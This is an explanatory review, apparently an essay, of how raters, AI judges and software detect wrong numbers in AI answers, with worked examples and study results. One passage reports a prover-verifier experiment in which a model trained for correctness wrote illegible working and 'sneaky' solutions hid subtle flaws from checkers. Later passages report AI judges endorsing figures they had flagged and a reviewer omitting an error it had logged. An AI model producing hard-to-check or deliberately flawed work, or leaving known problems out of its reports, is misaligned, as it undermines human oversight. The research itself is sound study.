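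Kamoi and colleagues avoided both raters and sampling by having software for formal logic check each step. Suppose a model is given the premises "A implies B", "B implies C" and "A", and correctly concludes C. If its last step derives C from B and "A implies B", the software rejects that step because it needed "B implies C". The team trained two small models on 40,000 steps labelled this way and tested them on maths in ordinary language. The chance that a model scored a correct step above a wrong one rose from 67% to 77% for one model and from 76% to 86% for the other. These labels are accurate about logic but can't catch false premises, so if a solution starts with the wrong population for Northport and reasons correctly from there, every later step passes.

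### Atomic facts

Ordinary prose has no numbered steps, so the usual method is to split it into atomic facts, short statements that each make a single claim. A checker, usually an AI model, looks for evidence for each one. FActScore, a 2023 method, made the approach popular for long AI answers. Strong and Vlachos (2025), in *TSVer*, use a descendant of it to compare a model's explanation of a verdict with one written by a person:

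precision = supported facts in the model's text / all facts in the model's text

recall = facts in the person's text that the model's text supports / all facts in the person's text

The Northport sentence makes three claims, two of them true, so its precision is 2/3. If the answer added seven true claims about opening hours, its precision would rise to 9/10, even though the wrong figure would still be there. Rewarding precision would therefore encourage padding. Rewarding recall discourages a model from leaving things out, but neither measure gives extra weight to the number a reader is likely to act on.

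Each fact also has to make sense by itself. A checker can't verify "It now spends $80 per resident" without knowing which city, service and year it refers to. Whoever splits the sentence has to write "Northport spent $80 per resident on libraries in 2023" instead, and may introduce a mistake.

### Real numerical claims

Fact-checking websites supply a large stock of real claims that somebody has already checked. V, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *QuanTemp*, collected 15,514 claims with numbers or dates from 45 fact-checking organisations. They sorted the claims into four types:

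- Statistical claims (47%) state a quantity, such as an unemployment rate.
- Temporal claims (27%) depend on when something happened.
- Interval claims (15%) give a range, such as a typical payment of $1,300 to $1,400.
- Comparison claims (11%) set one quantity against another, such as "20 times more" reports of side effects.

Software assigned most of these types, and when two people reviewed 250 of them, 199 were right.

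The researchers then tested whether splitting a claim helps software judge it true, false or conflicting (partly right). One method, ClaimDecomp, turns the claim into yes-or-no questions, and another, Program-FC, turns it into a list of statements to verify in order. The software searched for evidence on each question or statement, and a language model gave the verdict. The table shows macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to the three verdicts. Always answering "false", the most common verdict, would score 24.

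| Type of claim | Whole claim | Program-FC | ClaimDecomp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | 49.6 | 52.2 | 53.3 |
| Temporal | 60.3 | 56.8 | 61.5 |
| Interval | 48.8 | 47.1 | 56.0 |
| Comparison | 40.7 | 49.0 | 53.6 |
| All | 52.5 | 53.4 | 57.1 |

Splitting helped most with comparisons, which makes sense because a checker has to look up at least two quantities. It barely helped with temporal claims, and Program-FC made the results worse for both temporal and interval claims. The best overall score in the paper was 58.32, achieved using ClaimDecomp and a language model trained on financial calculations.

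Even with the fact-checkers' own explanations as evidence, V and colleagues' standard model scored only 62.9, about six points more than with ClaimDecomp and a web search. Two computer scientists reviewed the questions and statements for 20 claims. They gave both methods about 4.5 out of 5 for covering the whole claim, but only about 3 out of 5 for the usefulness of the evidence found.

One of the claims is a real political example of the Northport error. Someone claimed that under a Republican tax plan, American families making $86,000 would see an average tax increase of $794. That was the average increase among only the 8 million households earning up to $86,100 whose taxes would rise, about 6.5% of the nearly 122 million households in that income range. ClaimDecomp asked separately about the amount and the average, and the software correctly judged the claim false. Program-FC left the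 claim almost whole, and the software judged it conflicting.

### Choosing the years

Strong and Vlachos studied claims about change over time, where a checker also has to choose the right period. They matched 304 claims from 41 fact-checking organisations with 400 sets of yearly statistics from the website Our World in Data.

Annotators worked on each claim in two rounds. In the first, they read the claim and the fact-checkers' article, then selected the relevant statistics and years and explained their choices. In the second, different annotators saw the claim and the selected evidence, but not the article, and gave a verdict with a written justification. The researchers showed them averages, trends and other calculated figures, but their justifications still contained few numbers. So the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write up to five numerical statements about the data, and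 asked the annotators to pick the true ones. This made the justifications more precise. If most annotators disagreed with the fact-checkers' verdict, the claim went through the process again.

People agreed fairly well on whether the whole claim was right (kappa of 0.77) but less well on which of GPT-4o's individual numerical statements to select (0.61), even though splitting should in principle make judgement easier.

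Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 did best of the models Strong and Vlachos tested, giving the right verdict 63.6% and 62.9% of the time. About 54% of the claims in the dataset were false, so a system that called every claim false would have scored within about ten points of both. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which may do better.

Adding a single year of data can change the verdict on a claim. In 2021 Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, made a claim about the country's emissions and economic growth since 1990. Fact-checkers criticised him for relying on figures that left out 2020, the first year of the pandemic. The annotators included that year, but Gemini used 1990 to 2019 and found support for the claim.

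This mistake would barely lower the paper's score for choosing the right years. That score is the number of years included in both the model's choice and the correct one, divided by the number included in either, which here is 30/31, or 0.97. A rating tool that scored each part separately would therefore give Gemini nearly full marks for the period, even though this mistake made its verdict wrong.

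### Training models to write checkable solutions

Raters can check an answer in parts more easily if the model writes it in clear steps. In the OpenAI experiment with helpful and "sneaky" solutions, Kirchner and colleagues gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution to a school maths problem, including the working as well as the final answer. Before the researchers trained the model, the contractors could reliably tell right solutions from wrong ones. After they trained it only to get the right answer, the contractors became slower and less accurate, especially on problems that the model often got wrong. The model had started solving each problem in several ways within one solution, and its working eventually became almost unintelligible.

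Training the model to convince a smaller checking model prevented this. By the end, contractors could judge the helpful solutions as accurately as those from before training, and the model solved many more problems. The method worked with a checker trained with about a thousandth of the larger model's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and with a checker as large as the model, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow.

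The sneaky solutions suggest why checking in parts could help. Early ones had several obvious mistakes, while later ones often had a single subtle flaw, such as an equation that didn't match the problem's wording. When GPT-4 scored small portions of these solutions, the average score rose from round to round, but the lowest score stayed very low. So a checker that examined each portion could still find the flaw in a mostly sound solution. The human results for sneaky solutions are weaker evidence, because they come from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed.

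*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model that learned to write checkable solutions solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the one trained only for correctness. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

Kim and Lee tried to avoid this problem by dividing the work between two models. A solver is trained only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites its solution in a form that a small checker can follow, keeping the same answer. On a test of 1,024 problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A model trained by a method similar to OpenAI's scored 22.3%, but it had no chance to reason before writing its solution, which may explain part of the gap.

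The experiment used small, old models. Kim and Lee observed that the translated solutions became shorter and better organised, but about 43% of them had wrong answers. Because the experiment had no human raters, we don't know whether people would catch those wrong answers more easily. A translator could also hide a mistake by tidying up the clumsy step that would have revealed it.

### Where splitting fails

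An answer can mislead even when every claim in it is true. Suppose someone corrects the Northport sentence to say that the library budget rose by 60% from $20 million and that the city now spends $40 per resident. All three claims now pass. But if the city had 500,000 residents in 2015, it was already spending $40 per resident that year ($20 million / 500,000), while a reader would naturally infer that spending per resident had risen. To catch this, a rater has to check what readers would infer from the sentence as well as what it states.

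V and colleagues give the example of a real claim that American immigration authorities spend four times as much to detain someone for a year as public schools spend on a student. Even if both amounts are right, the comparison wrongly implies that people are normally detained for a year or more. The researchers told question reviewers to look for implications like this one, but a rule that only pulls out each number would miss it.

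Splitting can also remove the context that makes a number true or false. One politician said that discretionary spending had risen by "20-some percent" in two years excluding the economic stimulus, and by over 80% including it. Program-FC broke this claim into fragments, one of which was roughly that spending had risen "if you don't include", with the excluded item missing. The software rated the claim true. When ClaimDecomp kept the stimulus in its question, the software rated the claim conflicting.

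Splitting an answer into claims also doesn't give raters knowledge they lack. A rater can separate a test's 95% accuracy from the conclusion that a positive result means a 95% chance of disease, and still accept both, as many of the Harvard doctors and students probably would have. Asking what group each percentage refers to might help, because the accuracy is a share of everyone who takes the test, while the conclusion is about only the people who test positive. None of the studies above tested whether that question would change raters' minds.

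Finally, small error rates add up. If a rater judges each part correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of judging all ten parts of an answer correctly is:

0.95¹⁰ = 0.60

If a rater has a 5% chance of marking any correct part of an answer as wrong, and these mistakes are independent, an answer with ten correct parts has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, and an answer with 20 has a 64% chance. If a developer rejected every answer with a marked part, training would favour answers that contain fewer numbers.

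## How well AI judges detect wrong numbers

An answer split into 20 claims requires 20 checks, and developers often give this work to an AI judge instead of a human rater. AI judges can do statistical calculations that few raters can. But they learned from text written by people and, like people, may give too much weight to precise-looking figures.

### A confidence interval that can't be right

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether six language models discount impossible statistics. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think. Each one read an office group chat in which four sources gave figures for the same quantity, then gave its own best estimate. In the venture capital chats, the quantity was the share of customers that a company keeps. In the marketing chats, it was the revenue earned per dollar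 of advertising, and in the public health chats, the share of a county's residents with a disease.

The researchers varied how one source, usually an analyst, supported its figure. The source gave a bare claim, a sensible description of its method, or that description with either valid or impossible statistics. Two other versions used technical jargon that didn't suit the task.

In one venture capital chat, the analyst says that 75% of 2,400 customers stayed. The valid version adds a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78%. The impossible version gives 74.97% to 75.03%. The standard error for a sample of this size is:

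√(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) = 0.0088, or 0.88 percentage points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so this one should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%, a width of 3.5 points. The analyst's interval is 0.06 points wide, about 58 times too narrow. Because the width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, an interval that narrow would require about 8 million customers.

The flaws in the other two settings are harder to spot and more debatable. Arithmetic alone rules out the interval, but not the numbers in these settings. The marketing analyst reports a p-value of 0.00003 from an experiment in 14 regions. There are 3,432 ways to choose 7 regions out of 14, so a permutation test, which compares the result with those from every possible choice, can't give a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. But the analyst never mentions a permutation test, and other tests don't have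 this limit. The public health source reports a correlation of 0.97. Pradhan and Goley calculate that measurement error limits this correlation to about 0.75, but they also cite published values of up to about 0.87, so the limit can't be firm.

### The same claim alone and among other sources

When the models saw the claim alone and had to review its statistics, all six identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time. Five identified the problem with the correlation 75% to 97% of the time, but GPT-5.4 did so only 20% of the time. No model identified the problem with the p-value more than 23% of the time.

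The models also criticised every valid claim. An AI judge like this can explain what is wrong with a bad figure, but a developer can't assume a figure is bad just because the judge objects to it. Its explanations can also contain errors. Sonnet described the interval as about 30 times too narrow instead of 58, perhaps because it compared half the expected interval with the whole reported one.

To measure how far the analyst swayed a model's estimate in the group chat, Pradhan and Goley used this formula:

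influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

If the analyst says 49%, the others average 82% and the model estimates 55%, the analyst's influence is (55 − 82) / (49 − 82) = 0.82. When all the other sources disagreed with the analyst, valid statistics gave the analyst more influence than a description of the method alone. Impossible statistics increased the analyst's influence by about 74% as much as valid ones did, averaged over the three settings.

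The results behind this average differ widely between settings. The next table shows the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence for three of the models. A share of 25% would mean the four sources had equal weight. Unlike the 74% figure, the table includes chats in which some of the other sources agreed with the analyst.

| Setting | Model | Method only | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
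|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture capital | Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Venture capital | Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| Venture capital | GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| Public health | Opus 4.5 | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Public health | Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| Public health | GPT-5.4 | 61% | 69% | 76% |

For these three models, the impossible interval added almost nothing to the analyst's influence. The other three models gave it some weight, but less than they gave the valid interval. This doesn't fit the claim in the paper's abstract that impossible intervals get the same weight as valid ones.

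In public health, all six models gave the source more influence when it reported a correlation of 0.97 than when it reported the valid 0.71. Five of them could usually identify the problem when they saw the claim alone, so this result is the paper's best evidence that models fail to use a check they can perform. The marketing result is similar but is weaker evidence, because the models rarely recognised that flaw.

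The models' written reasoning also shows that they often endorsed a source after noticing a problem with its numbers. When shown the impossible interval, the three Claude models questioned the statistic in 15% to 29% of trials, but still endorsed the source in about half to three quarters of those trials. In one trial, Opus called the interval "extraordinarily narrow", then described the analyst's figure as the most methodologically rigorous and adopted it exactly.

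To look for the problem inside Qwen and OLMo, Pradhan and Goley also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity in one setting and tested them in another. The classifiers separated valid from impossible statistics well when the claim appeared alone (0.87 and 0.88, where 0.5 is chance). In the group chat, they scored barely above chance (0.52 and 0.56), though simple classifiers could have missed a signal that the models stored in a more complex form.

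The models in this experiment were combining sources, not grading answers for a reward. An AI judge comparing two long answers is in a similar position, because it isn't told which figure to examine. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2025) found some evidence that comparing is harder. The researchers altered science answers from Reddit by reversing a statement or swapping a term. GPT-4o was right 67% of the time when judging answers one at a time, but only 60% when it saw the original and altered answers side by side. However, the errors weren't numerical, and three of the eight other models were more accurate when they saw the answers side by side.

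### Telling the judge what to check

Pradhan and Goley found that a general instruction to evaluate the sources critically made little difference. They then gave the models a checklist of the right tests, including whether the precision fitted the sample size and whether a correlation exceeded known limits. The table shows the analyst's influence when all the other sources disagreed, averaged over the three settings.

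| Model | Impossible statistics, no checklist | Valid statistics, no checklist | Impossible statistics, with checklist | Valid statistics, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

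The checklist made Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 give less weight to impossible statistics, but also to valid ones. The other three models gave valid statistics more weight with the checklist, and two of them also gave more weight to impossible ones. Pradhan and Goley conclude that such instructions make models more sceptical of statistics in general instead of better at telling valid ones from impossible ones.

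The researchers' figures support a more favourable reading. With the checklist, the gap between the influence of valid and impossible statistics widened for all six models, from at most 0.10 to between 0.11 and 0.28. This gap matters more than how much an AI judge trusts figures in general when it compares two answers. The checklist still worked poorly, since Opus gave impossible statistics more than half as much influence as valid ones. The researchers also had to know in advance which kinds of error to expect, and tests for intervals and correlations wouldn't help a judge compare two cake pans.

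### Whether preference training is the cause

Pradhan and Goley raise the possibility that AI judges learned to trust precise figures from human raters who trusted them too. They test this in an appendix using OLMo 3, whose developers released versions from several stages of training. The table shows how much more influence valid statistics had than impossible ones at each stage.

| Stage of training | Extra influence of valid statistics | 95% interval |
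|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 0.02 | −0.01 to 0.05 |
| Preference training | 0.02 | −0.01 to 0.05 |
| Verifiable rewards, first version | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.07 |
| Verifiable rewards, second version | 0.06 | 0.04 to 0.09 |

The models' tendency to miss wrong numbers existed before preference training, which did not remove it. Training on verifiable rewards may have reduced it slightly.

Preference training may have slightly weakened a related ability. OLMo's ability to discount unsuitable jargon fell from 0.44 to 0.39 at that stage, then rose to 0.53 and 0.61. These figures come from the paper's table, although its text describes a steady improvement.

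Pradhan and Goley suggest that models overlook wrong numbers because of the text they first learn from. Published statistics are nearly always consistent with the methods described beside them, so a model can predict such text well without checking whether the two match. This is plausible, but they didn't test OLMo before it trained on example answers. They also had no intermediate versions of the Claude models or GPT-5.4, so preference training could have contributed to the problem in those models. For OLMo, though, leaving out the preference data would not have produced a judge that checks numbers.

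### Units in graded answers

AI judges can make mistakes about units even when they have an answer key. In *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2025) asked three models to grade answers to GSM8K word problems against the key, then checked 100 of each model's verdicts by hand.

| AI judge | Rate of wrongly accepting | Rate of wrongly rejecting |
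|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27b | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 10% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4% | 0% |

Every error involved units. On general-knowledge questions, the corresponding rates for Gemma were only 4% and 1%. The paper doesn't describe the individual mistakes. The grading instructions may have contributed, because they treated "10" and "$10" as equivalent but didn't cover missing or wrong units.

Gemma's only errors were accepting wrong answers, and GPT-4o's only errors were rejecting correct ones, so a developer could use one to check the other. If both graded the same answers with these error rates, they would disagree whenever either was wrong, and a person could review only the disagreements. But with so few verdicts, a kind of error that never appeared could easily have a true rate of several percent. All three models are also old by the standards of 2026.

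### Errors planted in spreadsheets and papers

AI judges do much better when they have a full worked solution to compare with. In *MBABench*, Yen, Poeltl and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a list of criteria and a correct workbook for each of seven finance tasks, then asked it to grade copies with planted errors. It caught all nine errors in final calculations, starting values and the signs of numbers. With only nine errors, though, a judge that catches just 72% of such errors would still have about a 5% chance of catching them all.

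Gemini missed both planted errors in absolute references, which keep a formula pointing at a fixed cell when someone copies it. For example, a formula might convert dollars to euros using an exchange rate in one cell. Without an absolute reference, the first row is right, but copies in the rows below take the rate from the wrong cells.

Workbooks that AI agents had built were harder to grade. Across all the criteria, Gemini's verdicts agreed with 92% of 408 expert annotations, but on final calculations they matched the experts' verdicts for only 9 of 12 workbooks. Gemini did catch one error that comparing final figures would have missed. An agent had added up the wrong set of quarters, but the quarterly values were so similar that it still got the expected total.

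AI models still have difficulty finding errors in spreadsheets. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), whose fault types include double counting and mismatched units, names error diagnosis as one of the main bottlenecks. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the eight models tested, with 34.89% accuracy across all the benchmark's tasks, including those that don't involve finding errors.

How well AI judges detect wrong numbers in research papers depends heavily on the model and the kind of error. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older open models on 145 errors planted in manuscripts. When asked for an ordinary review, Pixtral-Large caught about 70% of invalid statistical claims and p-value errors, but only 20% to 36% of numeric contradictions. Qwen2.5-VL caught 17% to 28% of the statistical errors and 1% to 3% of the contradictions. Telling the models to verify the manuscript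 raised their overall detection rate from 12.1% to 22.2%.

The reviewing system in *ProReviewer* (2026) was tested on 115 papers, each with one planted error, and found 27% of the errors. Most of its failures came from overlooked numerical inconsistencies and mistakes about which of two things caused the other. In other cases, the system recorded the error in its working log but left it out of the review, much as the Claude models questioned the impossible interval but still endorsed the source.

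Newer models seem to do better. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) reported that GPT-5 found 39.1% of planted errors when it could submit ten passages per paper. This probably understates its ability, because the researchers used two models to plant the errors and discarded any error that the model that planted it could find. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.5 with a structured reviewing method found 61% of planted errors in astrophysics papers and 81% in machine learning papers. The most capable systems found 57% to 73% of the subtlest errors, while reviewers built on open-weight models found fewer than 5% of even the blatant ones. Both studies planted many kinds of errors, so the detection rates for wrong numbers alone could be higher or lower.

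### Errors that people and AI judges share

Few studies have given people and AI judges the same planted errors. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) mentions an experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw, and GPT-4 did better. The paper doesn't describe the flaw as numerical. In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study described earlier, people complemented the AI by judging the sentences where its confidence was low.

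AI judges could complement people in checking technical statistics. Many researchers misread p-values and confidence intervals, and few raters would calculate how wide an interval should be, but all six of Pradhan and Goley's models identified the impossible interval when given it alone. People may do better with figures they can look up one by one. The basketball fact-checkers found roughly 91% of the wrong numbers, assuming they missed numbers independently, while Pixtral-Large found at most 36% of the numeric contradictions. But these tasks were very different, and the fact-checkers had passed a test.

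A number that people or AI judges have just seen can sway their judgment, which psychologists call anchoring. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) tested this with grammatical errors. In a passage with four errors, GPT-4o reported one when the prompt suggested no number and six when it suggested six. The five it added were trivial or not errors at all. A Claude model reported 11 errors in another passage, but only two when the prompt suggested two. If the same happens with numerical errors, telling a judge how many to expect could make it invent some or leave some out.

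Precise-looking statistics may also mislead both AI judges and human raters, but Pradhan and Goley's experiment can't confirm this because it had no human participants. They say that people see through recognisably impossible precision, but it is not known how raters would respond to the same chats.

How much an AI judge adds to a human rater depends on how much their errors overlap. Suppose that a rater misses 40% of wrong numbers and an AI judge misses 30%. If they miss numbers independently, 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% get past both. If the rater also misses everything that the judge misses, 30% get past both, and the rater catches nothing that the judge doesn't.

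A panel of AI judges can also share an error. The six models Pradhan and Goley tested came from four families, but all six gave the public health source more influence when it came with the implausible correlation than when it came with the valid one. A majority vote would therefore not have corrected the error.

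## Automatic checks with code, units and statistical rules

Developers can have software redo a calculation, follow the units through it, test statistics against rules that real results must obey, or compare the result with an answer key. Confident wording and neat layout mislead both people and AI judges, but a program that multiplies 17 by 24 gets 408 however the answer it is checking is presented. A person or a model still has to tell the program what to calculate, though, and each kind of check misses different errors.

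### Redoing the calculation

Two lines of code, one for the area of each pan, are enough to settle the cake pan question, because whoever wrote them chose to compare areas. A model that treats any two 9-inch pans as the same size would write code that compares 9 with 9, and the wrong answer would pass the check. A computer will also calculate 100 − 20 + 20 correctly, but the right calculation for a price that falls 20% and then rises 20% is 100 × 0.8 × 1.2.

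Findeis and colleagues, who planted the factual errors described earlier, built an AI judge at Apple, called an evaluation agent, that chooses its own checks. To compare two answers, it first asks a language model set questions about each one, such as whether the text involves arithmetic that needs careful checking. The replies determine which of three tools it runs. The first splits the text into single facts and searches the web for each. The second runs code and can write its own tests for a program. The third uses code to check mathematics, and the researchers added it after the general code tool did poorly on maths in early trials. A language model then reads the two answers with the tools' findings and picks the better one. If no tool looks useful, an ordinary AI judge decides.

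The table shows how often two ordinary judges picked the right answer, with and without the agent. Guessing would score 50%.

| Test | Simple judge | Simple judge with agent | ArenaHard judge | ArenaHard judge with agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pairs with planted factual errors | 63% | 81% | 78% | 80% |
| 483 maths problems from RewardMATH | 75.4% | 92.8% | 87.9% | 92.6% |

Both judges used GPT-4o and differed only in their instructions and in how software read their verdicts. The simple judge was told to say which text was better. The ArenaHard judge had longer instructions, which included writing its own answer before comparing the two texts. It scored 15 points higher on the factual errors than the simple judge, almost as large a gain as the simple judge got from the tools. The tools helped the ArenaHard judge get only about two more pairs right in every hundred. A developer who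 tested the tools only on the simple judge would credit them with a gain that a better prompt could mostly have achieved.

The tools helped more on the RewardMATH problems, adding almost five points even for the stronger judge. They failed on a harder set of 116 school word problems from GSM8K, all of which GPT-4o had got wrong. The researchers paired each correct answer with GPT-4o's wrong one. Accuracy with the tools was only around 56%, or 65 pairs, compared with the 58 expected from guessing. The ArenaHard judge did better without the agent than any judge did with it.

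The selection of problems may explain this, since the RewardMATH problems were not chosen because GPT-4o failed on them. GPT-4o also directed the checking, so if it misread a problem when solving it, it probably misread it again when deciding what to calculate. If this explanation is right, recomputation is good at catching arithmetic slips but bad at catching misunderstandings, much like double entry by people.

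When Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o a code interpreter and web search without the agent's other steps, its accuracy didn't noticeably improve on any of four test sets, and it often failed to give its verdict in the required format. On simple programming tasks, where the ordinary judges were already right more than 97% of the time, the full agent lowered accuracy by up to nine percentage points. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones may need less guidance to use tools well.

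### Following the units

Dimensional analysis treats a quantity as a number attached to a kind of thing, such as a length, a mass or a time. Only quantities of the same kind can be added or compared. When quantities are multiplied or divided, so are their kinds:

(length / time) × time = length

A program that applies these rules would catch the confusion between litres per foot and litres per second in the leaking-boat problem, because length and time are different kinds of quantity.

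It would not catch a common and more dangerous mistake. Suppose that the right dose of a medicine is 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and a child weighs 20 pounds:

20 lb × 0.4536 kg/lb = 9.07 kg

9.07 kg × 15 mg/kg = 136 mg

Someone who reads the 20 pounds as 20 kilograms gets 20 × 15 = 300 mg, which is 2.2 times the right dose. Pounds and kilograms both measure mass, so the two calculations have the same dimensions:

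(mass of medicine / mass of child) × mass of child = mass of medicine

Checking dimensions shows whether a formula has the right form, but it doesn't catch errors of scale. An incorrect conversion of 500 micrograms to 5 milligrams, instead of 0.5, passes the check because both quantities are masses.

To catch these errors, software also has to store the size of each unit, so that it converts pounds to kilograms before cancelling them, and it has to find the units in the text. If the parent's question gives the weight in pounds and the answer just says "for a weight of 20, give 300 mg", a program that reads only the answer has no unit to convert. Unit checks also miss some wrong denominators. Northport's $80 per cardholder and $40 per resident are both dollars per person, unless someone has defined cardholders and residents as separate units.

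*CoSineVerifier* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) lets a small language model (4 billion parameters) run Python code or call a unit converter before deciding whether an answer to a science question matches a reference answer. These tools help when the two answers express the same value as different formulas or in different units. Feng and colleagues report that wrong calculations were the largest cause of mistakes in existing checkers.

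The checker also has to allow for rounding. The weight of a 5 kg object is 49 newtons if a student takes gravity as 9.8 m/s² and 49.05 newtons if the student uses 9.81. A tolerance of 1% would correctly accept both answers, but it would also accept 101 as the number of people in a room of 100. How much error to allow depends on whether the number is a measurement or a count, which the checker can't determine from the digits alone.

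Feng and colleagues first trained the model on 29,339 examples of successful tool use, after which its verdicts were right 76% of the time when it used a tool. They then applied reinforcement learning with these rewards:

| Verdict | With a tool | Without a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.5 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.5 |

Accuracy with tools rose to 90%. The rewards also favour unnecessary tool calls, since a model gets an extra 0.5 for using a tool even when it would have been right without one.

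On Sci-Bench, a set of 2,500 verdicts, the finished checker was right 89.7% of the time, compared with 87.5% for OpenAI's o3, the best of the other models tested. A version without tools scored 85.9%, but it started from a different model and was trained differently, so the tools may not explain the whole gap. These scores cover many kinds of question and don't show how often the checker catches a wrong unit.

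Most of the training labels came from other AI models. Three models judged each answer three times, and the researchers kept only the answers on which the nine verdicts differed. If all three models made the same mistake about a unit, the researchers discarded the answer as easy. The checker also needs a reference answer. A pharmacist could supply one for the child's dose, but nobody has done so for most of the figures in an AI's health advice.

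### Statistics that can't be right

Some published figures are impossible whatever the data were, and software can find them without a reference answer. The GRIM test (short for granularity-related inconsistency of means) checks whether a reported average could come from the reported number of people. Suppose that 28 people each give a whole-number score and a report puts the mean at 5.19. The total would have to be 28 × 5.19 = 145.32, but whole numbers can't add up to that. The nearest possible means are:

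145 / 28 = 5.18

146 / 28 = 5.21

So either 5.19 or the number of people is wrong. *Tools of the data detective*, a review of such methods, gives the example of a mean of 6.98 from 25 people, where the closest possible values are 6.96 and 7.00. It adds that a failed test is probably due to carelessness, and only rarely to dishonesty.

The same reasoning works on percentages in ordinary prose. If an AI answer includes the claim that 45% of 12 patients improved, at least one of those numbers is wrong, because 5 of 12 is 42% and 6 of 12 is 50%.

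GRIM gets weaker as groups get larger. With 28 scores, only 28 of every 100 two-decimal values are possible, so a wrong mean picked at random would fail 72% of the time. With 100 scores or more, every two-decimal value is possible, so the test can't detect a wrong mean. GRIM can also raise a false alarm if the scores aren't whole numbers. If each of the 28 people's scores is an average of four answers, the mean comes from 112 answers and can be 5.19 (581 / 112), which GRIM would reject for 28 whole-number scores.

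A program called statcheck applies a similar idea to p-values, as Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) describe in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*. The program converts an article to plain text and looks for test results in American Psychological Association (APA) format. Each result has a test statistic, its degrees of freedom (which depend on the size and design of the study) and a p-value. The program recalculates the p-value from the first two and compares it with the reported one. If the two p-values disagree, it flags an inconsistency, or a gross inconsistency if they also fall on opposite sides of the 0.05 threshold.

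The program allows for rounding. It accepts the result "t(28) = 2.0, p < .05", even though it calculates a p-value of 0.055, because the reported t could have been rounded from anything between 1.95 and 2.05. The p-values for that range run from 0.0498 to 0.0613, so the true p-value could be below .05.

Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck on 30,717 psychology articles, and it could read about 258,000 of the results. Half of the articles with readable results had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had a gross inconsistency. Experts had reviewed most of these articles before publication.

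### The dispute over false alarms

Researchers who run many tests often raise their p-values to account for results that look significant by chance. A corrected p-value no longer matches its test statistic, so statcheck flags it. Schmidt (2016) points out in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* that the program can therefore flag a paper that made the right correction and pass one that neglected it.

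Schmidt had a personal reason to look into this, because the program had flagged 18 results in a paper Schmidt co-wrote. Fourteen were false alarms and four were real mistakes, including "F(1, 7) = 3.74, p = .035", where the test statistic implies a p-value of 0.094. A mismatch shows that some number is wrong, but it doesn't show which one. The p-value was wrong in only one of the four real mistakes, and the test statistic or the degrees of freedom were wrong in the others.

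Statcheck's developers replied with a second study, *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017). They conceded that corrections were more common than they had estimated, but argued that this did not explain the high error rates in psychology. They reported that statcheck finds between 85.3% and 100% of inconsistencies, depending on assumptions and settings. Schmidt used their data to calculate a figure of 52%.

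Both figures can be right. Of 1,120 tests, statcheck correctly flagged 29, wrongly flagged 19 and failed to read 435. Schmidt estimated that it missed 27 inconsistencies in all. If 5% of the unread results were inconsistent, like the results overall, they account for about 22 of the 27. That leaves five missed among the results it did read:

29 / (29 + 5) = 85.3%

29 / (29 + 27) = 51.8%

Statcheck is good at checking the results it can read, but it misses many because it can't read them. Its false alarms are a base-rate problem, like the one with the genetic test. Statcheck wrongly flagged only about 3% of the correct results it read, but so few results were wrong that these false alarms made up 40% of all flags (19 of 48).

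Böschen (2024), in *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, tested statcheck on 187 short strings and found that tiny formatting changes make it fail. It misses "t(12)=1.2; p=.34" because of the semicolon, and a t-test with 1,234 degrees of freedom because of the comma. It also misclassifies many other statistics as chi-square. It gives no warning when it skips a result it can't read, so a clean report may mean either that the numbers agree or that the program never found them.

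Using statcheck seems to change what gets published. *Implementing Statcheck During Peer Review Is Related to a Steep Decline* compares two journals that introduced statcheck with two similar journals that didn't, covering more than 7,000 articles. Introducing it was related to a steep decline in inconsistencies. However, the journals were not assigned at random, and fewer inconsistencies don't necessarily mean fewer errors, because an author can remove a mismatch either by correcting the wrong number or by changing the p-value to fit it, much as some students forced their double entries to match.

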